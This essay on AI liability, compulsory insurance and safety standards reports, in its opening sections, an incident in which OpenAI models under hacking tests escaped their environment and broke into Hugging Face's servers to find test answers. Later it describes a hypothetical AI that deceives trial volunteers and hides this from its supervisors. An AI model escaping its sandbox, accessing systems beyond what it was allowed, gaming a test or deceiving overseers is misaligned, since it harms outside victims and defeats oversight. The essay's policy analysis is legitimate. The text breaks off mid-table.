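# Should liability and insurance rules for advanced AI come before safety standards?

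## Who pays, who sets the rules, and why the order matters

Governments have two main ways to deal with harm from artificial intelligence. Liability rules determine who pays after harm has happened, and insurance rules help ensure that they can pay. Safety standards specify in advance which precautions developers should take or which results they should reach. Most countries use both approaches for dangerous activities such as driving and flying, and many proposals for advanced AI include some of each. The dispute is over which to build first. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because their systems change quickly and have only a short record of accidents.

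### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company of about 200 people that runs a widely used online library of AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had reduced some of their usual refusals to do so. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that no employee had directed the models to do this or knew about it for several days.

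In a television interview, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the incident involved 17,000 actions in four and a half days (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). OpenAI later reported that its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also accessed a few user accounts on other companies' services.

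Instead of suing, Delangue asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, which record the engineers' requests and the steps the agents then took, and to commit $100 million of computing power for Hugging Face's community to build cyber defences. OpenAI had publicly committed to neither by 27 July, and no court or regulator was forcing it to, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI was, however, investigating the breach jointly with Hugging Face. It had also given the company access to its programme for cyber defenders and brought in the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Its statement contains no offer of payment. Delangue spoke on 31 July of "good conversations" with OpenAI, but no public agreement on the computing power appears to have followed.

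### Three questions in one event

Such an incident raises three separate questions that are easy to confuse: who pays for it, what precautions OpenAI had a duty to take, and who would have known about it if the victim had not noticed.

So far, each company seems to have carried its own costs. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at between $4 million and $15 million, and OpenAI said that its new security controls would add an average of 20% to the computing burden of some parts of training. Hugging Face did its own detection and clean-up. This is the usual starting point in law, where the victim bears a loss unless they can shift it to someone else by a claim or a bargain.

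Delangue called Hugging Face a "tiny startup" without "the legal resources or the will" to sue (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). Five weeks later Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion (Nusca, 2026, *It's official*), so a shortage of money can be only part of the explanation. Delangue also described OpenAI as a good partner, and firms seldom sue partners they expect to keep working with. The $100 million was to pay for a defence fund for a whole community, whereas a court awarding damages would start from Hugging Face's own losses. The owners of the other accounts presumably lost much less and have even less reason to hire a lawyer.

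The argument about precautions begins with a disagreement over what kind of event this was. Delangue called it the first autonomous agent cyberattack, which suggests a new hazard that the whole field must learn to handle. Some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test, which would make it one company's mistake. But Delangue also said in the CBS News interview that OpenAI's engineers had made mistakes, and he compared the agents to a dishwasher, which people leave to run by itself and which causes trouble if it leaks or somebody puts in the wrong product.

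The best evidence of carelessness is the sequence of dates in OpenAI's technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The decision is easier to fault in hindsight, though, and the staff on duty had no widely accepted rule for when a test of this sort has to end. The federal government did have a policy of reviewing models for up to 30 days before release, as Delangue's interviewer noted, but these models were still in development, so a precaution tied to release would have come too late.

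The public learned of the May and June warnings only in late August, when OpenAI published its report. It learned of the breach itself because Hugging Face had caught the intruder and said so. OpenAI's admission prompted an internal audit at Anthropic, which then disclosed similar incidents, and Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures came within a few weeks, after one victim with good security staff had spoken up, and it is hard to know how many of the accidents would have surfaced otherwise. Existing reporting duties may not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because Europe's rules may not reach the model that carried out most of the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Delangue wants disclosure of such attacks to be mandatory, and wants the traces so that outsiders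 can tell a human mistake from a fault in the system or the model. Courts would also need that information to judge how careful OpenAI was, and insurers would need it to set premiums that reflect that care.

On 29 September, a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California state court. LASST alleges unlawful and unfair business practices and says the Hugging Face hack diverted its own work and resources (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It is asking for a court order (injunction) barring OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). Because the injunction would cover only future conduct, it would not reimburse Hugging Face for what the hack cost it,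 even if the court granted it in full.

### The basic concepts

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Under negligence, that duty arises only if the injurer took less than reasonable care. A shopkeeper who leaves a spilled drink on the floor all afternoon owes compensation to the customer who slips on it, and one who mops it up at once probably does not. American lawyers often express reasonable care as a comparison that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is careless who skips a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

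B < P × L

If mopping costs $5 in staff time and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20,000 injury, the expected harm is $20, so the shopkeeper should have mopped. OpenAI could probably have worked out B, the cost of precaution, for the June test, since it knew what stopping would cost. P, the probability of harm, and L, the size of the loss, were harder to estimate. An internal team had already seen agents reach the internet, but those sightings were weak evidence of how often an escape would lead to a break-in at another company, or how much damage it would do there.

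Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. In many American states, the owner of a dog that bites a visitor pays even if the dog had never bitten anybody before. The court does not have to decide whether a better fence was worth the money. The owner decides that instead, and has reason to do so honestly, because the owner pays for both the fence and the bite.

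Product liability combines elements of strict liability and negligence. Someone whose new toaster catches fire must show that the toaster was defective and that the defect caused the fire, but need not show which factory worker made the mistake. For manufacturing defects, this is close to strict liability. When the complaint is about the design, American courts often ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which brings back much of the negligence test.

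A safety standard is a rule, set before any harm occurs, that specifies which precautions a developer must take or which outcomes it must reach. It applies even if no one is hurt, just as a landlord who ignores a building code's requirement for smoke alarms breaks the code even if the house never burns. Incident reporting is a duty or scheme to disclose accidents and near misses, and it doesn't prescribe precautions. An employer may have to notify the labour inspectorate when a worker falls from a scaffold, but that duty doesn't require the employer to build the next scaffold differently.

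Liability works poorly against people who cannot pay. A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay a damages award in full, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Suppose an uninsured driver whose only asset is $5,000 in savings causes a $500,000 injury. The victim never receives the other $495,000, and the prospect of owing it gives the driver little reason to slow down. This is why the law makes insurance compulsory for some activities, meaning that people must hold cover for harm to others before they carry on the activity. Most countries require it of drivers.

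Insurance can create two problems, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss, as when a cyclist with theft insurance stops using a second lock. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to want insurance most. For example, people who already know they need a root canal are the keenest buyers of dental insurance, so the insurer raises premiums to pay for their treatment, and people with good teeth drop out. Making insurance compulsory helps with adverse selection because low-risk customers cannot leave, but it does not by itself reduce moral hazard. To do that, an insurer has to reward or require care, which it can do only if it can see how customers behave.

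### The law in December 2026

People harmed by an AI system still rely mostly on ordinary tort law, the general rules on compensation for wrongs, which courts developed with other dangers in mind. Under a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, Lotz notes, defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A claimant must still prove a ground of liability, such as negligence. In the European Union, a revised product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. Legislators in the United States and the EU have added some transparency and audit duties for the largest developers. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's 2025 statute on frontier AI imposes a general duty on developers to carry insurance. No newer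 law appears to have created one, although legislatures moved quickly enough in 2026 that this could soon change. A developer may still need insurance for a particular activity, such as running cars on public roads, or to meet the terms of a customer's contract, and some insurers are writing AI exclusions into their policies.

### What "before" means

When people say that liability should come before standards, or the reverse, they can mean earlier in time or higher in priority. In the first sense, a legislature might pass a liability statute in 2027 and safety standards in 2029. Priority matters because legislators have limited time and political capital, and because they have to decide which rule yields when the two conflict, such as when a developer has met every official standard and still hurt somebody. Someone could want both regimes to start on the same day and still hold a firm view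 about which should take priority.

In the remaining, logical sense, one rule comes before another if the second cannot work without the first. Negligence requires a standard of care, because a court cannot find that a developer fell short of reasonable care without some idea of what that care was. Liability insurance depends on liability, because a policy pays only what its holder legally owes to others.

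Negligence law requires a standard of care, but legislators don't have to write that standard first. Courts have long worked it out case by case, partly from what careful people in a trade already do, so negligence law could operate for years before anyone wrote the standards down. Courts can do this only when someone sues, however, and Hugging Face's decision not to sue took away an early chance for a court to say what care a developer owes when it tests a model that can hack. Safety statutes can also affect liability. American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, or as negligence in itself, so a standard that legislators passed purely to prevent accidents can make lawsuits easier to win.

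### Five positions

Advocates of settling liability first expect that developers who know they will pay for the harm they cause will take precautions that no regulator would have known to require. Others would begin with compulsory insurance, so that defendants have money to compensate victims and insurers have their own reason to monitor developers. Those who would start with safety standards and incident reporting argue that some harms are too large for any payment to repair, and that outsiders can currently see little of what developers do. Another proposal would give developers some protection from lawsuits if they satisfy an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to check AI developers or systems against safety outcomes. Supporters of no-fault compensation would first set up a way to compensate injured people without requiring them to prove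 that anyone was careless, often in place of their right to sue.

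## The case for settling liability first

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for putting liability first. Training and deploying a frontier model exposes strangers to risks that the developer mostly doesn't bear. Economists call this a negative externality, and their textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. A government could try to do that with a tax, as some do with carbon, but Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a tax suits carbon better than AI. Officials can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide in advance, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, nobody can say in advance how much risk a training run adds, but once a model has hurt someone, the victim can often trace the harm to one system and the company behind it. Weil would therefore have developers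 pay after harm occurs, through the courts.

He prefers liability to rules written in advance largely because developers understand their own models better than any agency does, and even they don't yet know how to make very capable systems reliably safe. An agency can require precautions that already exist, but it has much more trouble requiring a company to discover new ones. A company that expects to pay for whatever goes wrong has a reason to look for them.

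Liability also requires less political agreement. People disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and a regulator has to settle on an answer before deciding how strict to be. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that liability adjusts by itself. Developers will have little to pay if the sceptics are right, but the prospect of large bills if the pessimists are right should make them careful now. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed "foom liability", which is extra liability for accidents with AI that rapidly becomes powerful. Its supporters similarly expect whoever has to pay to study the risks more carefully than politicians or a standards committee drawn from industry would.

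Weil mainly argues that liability should come first, with other tools filling its gaps. He accepts that lawsuits cannot deal with, for example, election interference or a company whose published research prompts a rival to rush. He also wants legislators to act early. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he was to set out the whole package of strict liability, compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages.

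### How a liable developer chooses its precautions

Suppose a developer spends x a year on precautions. The chance of an accident that year is p(x), which falls as x rises, and the accident would do harm worth L. A developer that must pay for all of the harm will try to minimise its total cost:

x + p(x)L

The developer keeps adding precautions as long as another dollar of spending cuts the expected harm, p(x)L, by more than a dollar. If spending can vary smoothly, the developer stops when −p′(x)L = 1, where p′(x) is the rate at which extra spending changes the probability of harm. When precautions are all-or-nothing, the developer compares the cost of each one with the expected harm it prevents.

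Say the accident would do $10 billion of damage and has a 2% chance of happening each year. Precaution A costs $50 million a year and cuts the chance to 1%. Precaution B costs a further $80 million and cuts it to 0.5%.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $200 million | $200 million |
| A | $50 million | 1% | $100 million | $150 million |
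| A and B | $130 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $180 million |

The developer buys A, which prevents $100 million of expected harm for $50 million, but not B, which would prevent only $50 million for $80 million. Buying A alone also has the lowest total cost for everyone combined, including the victims, though people who think no company should trade money against a chance of disaster will dislike it. If the accident would do $20 billion of damage, B would prevent $100 million of expected harm, and the developer would buy it without a legislature having to amend a rule.

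All this assumes that the developer can pay the $10 billion (discussed in a later section), that victims file claims, and that the developer estimates the risk correctly. If developers pay for only half of the harm they cause, A saves the company only $50 million, which is the same as its cost. If the company believes that the risk is 0.2% and that A would halve it, A seems to save only $10 million, so the company leaves it out.

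Such mistakes may not cancel out across the industry. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn of something like the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item's value. The companies keenest to deploy may be those that most underestimate the danger. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, which would make developers convince an insurer as well as themselves. He admits that this is a hybrid of liability and regulation.

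### Strict liability compared with negligence

A fully informed court applying Learned Hand's test to the same figures would find the developer careless for skipping A but not for skipping B. The developer would therefore buy A to avoid paying damages.

Under negligence, the court has to learn that a precaution existed, what it would have cost and how far it would have reduced the risk, while under strict liability only the developer has to know this. If the precaution is an unpublished technique that a few of the company's own researchers understand, a court applying negligence is unlikely to blame the company for leaving it out.

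Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts would find too little in industry custom, regulations or expert testimony to set a standard of care for frontier AI. He quotes a letter about SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, in which Anthropic described best practices in AI safety as "the subject of original scientific research". Weil imagines that OpenAI runs all the usual checks on a model, but someone then bypasses its safeguards and uses it for a huge internet scam. OpenAI would probably owe the victims nothing under negligence law, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak.

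He also thinks a court deciding a negligence case tends not to consider whether the developer should have trained or deployed the model at all. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

In the figures above, a developer that has bought A still causes $100 million a year of expected harm, which the victims bear under negligence. Suppose that deploying the model is worth $120 million a year to the developer and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence, the developer deploys it and gains $70 million a year, although the model costs society $30 million more than it brings in. Under strict liability, the developer bears the full $150 million cost and does not deploy it.

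Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks Weil is wrong about the law. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. It also cites a British judge who said in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead claimed that they took reasonable precautions.

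This shows that negligence law can apply to a decision to deploy, but it is less clear how often it would. A drug that is too harmful for anyone is an easy case, but a court would find it much harder to condemn a model that helps millions of people and endangers some. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss claims of this type before a jury hears them.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability concerns benefits that the developer doesn't capture. Suppose the public gains $60 million a year from the model on top of the developer's $120 million. Deployment is then worth $180 million and costs $150 million, but a strictly liable developer still refuses to deploy. Weil would fix this with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't affect the detailed choices developers make about a model's behaviour. If a developer has to pay whenever somebody misuses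 an answer about safe doses of a common medicine, it will train the model to refuse such questions too often, however large its subsidy.

That objection is convincing for advice, where useful and harmful answers look alike. It is weaker for incidents like the Hugging Face breach, since nobody outside OpenAI stood to gain from agents breaking into another company's servers. This contrast supports Abraham and Sharkey's argument in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule will suit every kind of AI harm.

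Another advantage of strict liability is that victims don't have to prove what happened inside the developer's company. Ramakrishnan would give them some of the same help under negligence law, by letting a jury infer carelessness solely from the fact that a model did something clearly flawed, such as an act that would be a crime if a person did it. Under that rule, Hugging Face could have put its case to a jury without finding out what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June.

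### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to pay for, and that the threat of a lawsuit afterwards can do little to prevent them. He would therefore make developers pay earlier, by having courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after a near miss. By this he means an accident small enough to pay for that could easily have been far worse. Someone must still have been harmed, because otherwise no one could sue.

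He gives the example of an AI system that has to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in compensation. The court also finds that deploying a system like this carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

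0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Divided among 100 people, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

Weil sets out the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one claimant's punitive award, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is that claimant's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how closely the claimant's type of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of that measure over all compensable injuries. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, CP / CT is 1/100 and the injuries are all alike, so S is $20 million.

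The last part of the formula addresses the risk that a developer might game the scheme by suppressing the small, visible accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen and said it was why the formula should give heavy weight to the link between the injury and the catastrophe.

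The simple version of the example probably charges the developer too little, because the developer did not know before deployment that the trial would go wrong. If it put the chance at one in ten, it expected to owe only $200 million in punitive damages, a tenth of the risk it was creating. The formula can correct for this by using the *expected* compensable harm, which would be $1 million instead of $10 million. Each award would then rise to $200 million, and the developer would owe $20 billion in total, which it may not be able to pay. Weil also suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm a system has actually done, but this would lose the correction.

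Weil recognises this limit. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If there are only ten, the damages fall far short of covering the worst cases, and he would then consider requiring official approval before a model's release.

The award also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can yet measure well. A jury that put the risk at 0.02% instead of 0.2% would award $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil hopes that testing models can narrow the range by estimating whether a system could cause a disaster by each possible route, and how likely it would be to do so. He adds that every safety policy relies on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. But he also says that jurors should judge the risk as it looked at the time of the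 decision, and should not raise their estimate because an accident followed. This limits their advantage, since they can use the accident to decide which routes to examine but not to estimate how likely those routes were.

American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally reserve them for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts have the power to make this change, and legislators could also make it for them. The change would give more victims a reason to sue. Even the owners of the few accounts that OpenAI's agents entered might find a share of a large punitive award worth claiming.

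### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

On 24 July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published two model bills for American states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for the worst accidents. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would declare frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers, settling a question that courts have left open.

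| | Catastrophic harm bill | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | 100 or more deaths, 500 or more serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion of property damage | Harm from a defective frontier model, with no minimum size |
| What victims must prove | That the model caused the harm | That the model was defective and caused the harm |
| Who pays | Frontier developers that helped to build or release the model | Developers, distributors and deployers that contributed to the harm |
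| Models that others have altered | A developer that publishes a model's weights answers for foreseeable catastrophes for five years | The developer pays unless it proves that an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm |

Both bills identify frontier developers by a suggested threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which states could change. Under both, liability is joint and several, so a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the liable companies, which can then recover the others' shares from them. Both would also void contracts that make a developer's customers cover its liability. The catastrophic harm bill exempts universities, cloud providers, users and ordinary businesses that build on a model.

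Neither bill includes Weil's damages for near misses or any duty to insure. The catastrophic harm bill therefore threatens developers most in the cases where they may be least able to pay. It also has an abrupt threshold, so victims would not have to prove fault after $1.1 billion of property damage but would have to show negligence or a defect after $900 million.

The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly fall below the catastrophic harm bill's thresholds. The product liability bill might not cover it either. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability generally applies to things a company has sold or distributed, but OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test.

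The product liability bill would also set out much of what a legislature expects of careful developers, as a safety standard would, although developers would have to pay only after harm occurred. Courts would have to consider whether people could have stopped the model in time, whether the developer protected its weights from theft, and whether independent testers looked for dangerous capabilities before release. Developers would have to keep records on all this for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

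### Proof, delay and juries

Even under strict liability, victims must prove what caused their loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose AI it was. A developer, a company that adapted the model and the person who used it may also share responsibility. Weil answers that most serious harms will be easier to trace than climate damage, which is true, but climate damage is very hard to trace. In the Hugging Face case, the public knows whose models were responsible because OpenAI identified them. The bills' rule on joint liability would help victims who cannot divide the blame among the companies that built a model, but only if they know which model was responsible.

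Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most claims settle before a court can set a precedent. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times. Weil replies that developers respond to the liability they expect, so a clear statute could influence them well before the first judgment. He says he is not arguing for leaving judges to make the law. His reply seems good where a statute is as specific as the Institute's catastrophic harm bill, but weaker for punitive damages, because nobody could predict their size until several juries had awarded some.

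AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without deep technical knowledge could shape AI development in unintended ways. Strict liability reduces this problem because a court doesn't have to decide how a careful developer would have tested its model. Experts can help with the remaining technical questions, though Ramakrishnan points out that many of them used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them.

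Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, criticizes American tort law more broadly. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), he describes a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after a hose broke and soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. Although the US Environmental Protection Agency considered the chemical unlikely to cause cancer, a San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, which was reduced to $21 million on appeal. Roundup's makers have since paid more than $10 billion over similar claims. Ball takes this as typical of juries overruling specialists, but the specialists were less united than he suggests. He lists the World Health Organization on the agency's side, though its cancer research arm had classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

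Ball's historical argument is more troubling for the liability-first view. In the mid-twentieth century, American judges and scholars expanded product liability for much the same reasons Weil gives. They expected manufacturers to compete on safety and insurers to support the system. But according to Ball, malpractice premiums rose by 30% a year from the late 1970s to the early 1980s, some towns could not get insurance, and many vaccine makers closed or left the American market. He compares the result to a casino, in which a few claimants win fortunes and most people with genuine injuries get nothing. He concedes that the evidence is mixed on how many lives the system saved.

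Ball would rather let developers and their customers divide the risks by contract, as a later section explains. Weil and Arnold agree that contracts can settle much between those two parties, but a bystander has no contract with anyone. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to any terms that covered being targeted by OpenAI's agents. Weil and Arnold add that needless lawsuits are least likely where the event that triggers liability is clear and rare. Medicine is the opposite, because patients often do badly even when their doctors are careful. By that reasoning, the history Ball cites counts more against the product liability bill, which covers everyday injuries, than against a bill under which liability begins at 100 deaths.

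In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball argues that liability alone does little to make companies guard against extreme risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such enormous costs. If he is right, developers don't minimise x + p(x)L when L is very large, and raising L will not help much. Near-miss damages and insurance premiums might help, since both turn a remote, enormous loss into a smaller one that managers can expect sooner.

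### The incentive not to look

Liability can also discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. Ramakrishnan explains that a company that tests for a danger and finds it creates evidence that claimants can later use to show that it knew. This is particularly worrying with frontier AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. Strict liability only partly solves the problem, because proof that the company knew can still bring punitive damages. Weil's formula reduces the reward for ignorance by counting what a developer should have known as well as what it did know, but a court would still have to work out what a proper investigation would have found.

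Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require developers to investigate and document their models' risks. That duty would apply before anyone was hurt, so it would itself be a safety standard. In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal for regulating AI through tort law, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026, he thought they were emerging, and that the law should require developers to investigate risks and give independent bodies the power to check that they do.

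## The case for compulsory insurance first

Supporters of compulsory insurance expect it to correct developers who underestimate their own risks. They also expect insurers to take over much of a regulator's work, including deciding which tests a model needs and checking that the developer runs them.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, both American law professors, made the general argument for regulation by insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Judges see only the evidence the two sides present, and government inspectors often visit only a small sample of businesses. Judges and inspectors don't lose money when they decide badly, but insurers do. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay claims that its premiums don't cover, and one that overestimates it loses customers to cheaper rivals. In a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Ben-Shahar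 and Logue conclude that insurers should often be better at regulating safety than agencies or courts.

Economists have usually stressed the opposite effect, moral hazard. The argument therefore works only if insurers' tools increase care more than the insurance itself reduces it.

### The insurer's tools

The simplest tool is the risk-based premium. The developer in the last section faced a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident but believed the chance was 0.2%. It left out precaution A, which cost $50 million and halved the risk, because A seemed to save only $10 million. Suppose an insurer covers the whole $10 billion, estimates the risk correctly and charges only enough to pay the expected claims. The premium is $200 million without A and $100 million with it, so the developer buys A even if its managers think the insurer overestimates the risk. The insurer only has to set the two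 premiums, without deciding, as a regulator would, whether every developer needs A. A developer for whom A would cost $150 million can pay the higher premium instead.

With a deductible, the policyholder pays the first part of every loss. A developer with a $20 million deductible would still bear the full cost of its small accidents, which limits moral hazard.

Insurers can also set conditions of cover. Many cyber insurers refuse to cover a company unless its staff log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. An AI insurer could require a developer to stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission. OpenAI's staff had no rule of this kind in June 2026. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers often turn a vague legal duty of reasonable care into specific instructions like these, years before a court would.

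The insurer then has to check that the developer follows the conditions. Car insurers track how some customers drive, and pollution insurers send engineers to inspect how landfills handle waste. After an accident, an insurer can investigate the claim and refuse to pay if the customer lied on its application. That encourages honesty, but it could leave victims with nothing unless the law requires the insurer to pay them anyway.

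Refusing cover altogether is a much stronger tool when insurance is compulsory, because a company that every insurer turns down has to stop. A few private insurers would then have something close to the power to license AI developers.

Insurers also pay for safety research that no single customer would fund. American car insurers finance an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings. They have a similar reason to encourage hidden tracking devices, which protect all cars because thieves can't tell which ones have a device. Other car owners don't pay the person who installs one, but a company that insures thousands of cars benefits from the drop in thefts. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often give owners who install the devices a 20% discount.

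Finally, insurers lobby for stricter rules, as car insurers did for compulsory airbags. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways in which liability insurers regulate their customers, one of which is dealing with public regulators.

### Trout's two-step test

Critics can point to many cases where insurers had these tools but made little use of them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout tries to work out when insurers do reduce harm. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. A note to his shorter article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), says that he finished the research before joining AIUC and that the company did not fund it.

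He begins by asking why a company might take too little care even without insurance. If it already took the right amount, insurance could only make things worse, through moral hazard. But if fireproofing a house also protects the houses on either side, an owner who ignores the neighbours' benefit spends too little, while an insurer covering the whole street has a reason to pay for more. The next question is whether insurers would in practice correct such failures by more than moral hazard adds to them.

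Trout finds several reasons why frontier developers take too little care. They are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, and precautions against rare disasters win few customers. Each company pays for its own safety research, but rivals can copy the results. One bad accident could turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power in 1979, yet each company would rather let the others pay to prevent it. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced.

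His evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is only suggestive, because none of it measures how much care would be enough. He cites press reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband a team that worked on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

Trout does not think the main problem is that developers are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they would owe). He estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, an amount the largest technology companies could pay themselves. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, the money matters less than having someone outside the AI race who studies the risk and can demand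 changes.

Trout sees much less need for insurers to regulate small accidents that hurt a developer's own customers. A chatbot that invents facts loses business, so its maker already has a reason to fix it. He sees a stronger case for rare, large accidents that hurt strangers. His example was a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. Seven months after he published it, OpenAI's agents did something similar on a smaller scale in the Hugging Face breach.

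Whether insurers would model and reduce AI risks depends partly on the size of the policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies with maximum payouts above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. In a new market, insurers usually prefer to sell small policies, do little modelling and learn the risk from claims. They can't do that when one claim could ruin them. Trout also finds that insurers prevent more losses when they specialise in one industry, and that mutuals do particularly well because the policyholders who own them keep the savings.

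### What insurers sell now

AIUC's standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, sets out safeguards that a company must have and tests that its agents must pass. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, has bought a policy that depends on certification against this standard. Since 2018, Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold cover that pays out if an AI model performs worse than its seller promised. Armilla, a start-up that works with underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, sells cover for losses from chatbot errors. The limits for such policies reach about $25–50 million.

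These products mostly help AI companies reassure business customers, so they cover the accidents that Trout thinks developers already have good reason to avoid. But they show that insurers can attach a private safety code to a policy without a government requiring it.

Developers also carry ordinary business insurance, and brokers told Trout that it would probably pay for most kinds of AI loss seen up to 2025, such as copyright claims. But these policies almost always exclude radiological harm, acts resembling war and failures of critical infrastructure. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic have been unable to buy enough cover even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face. He doubts that the market will produce catastrophe cover without a push from government.

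### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

Trout compares a badly designed insurance requirement with a better one.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small, frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes, such as those involving biological weapons or critical infrastructure |
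| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
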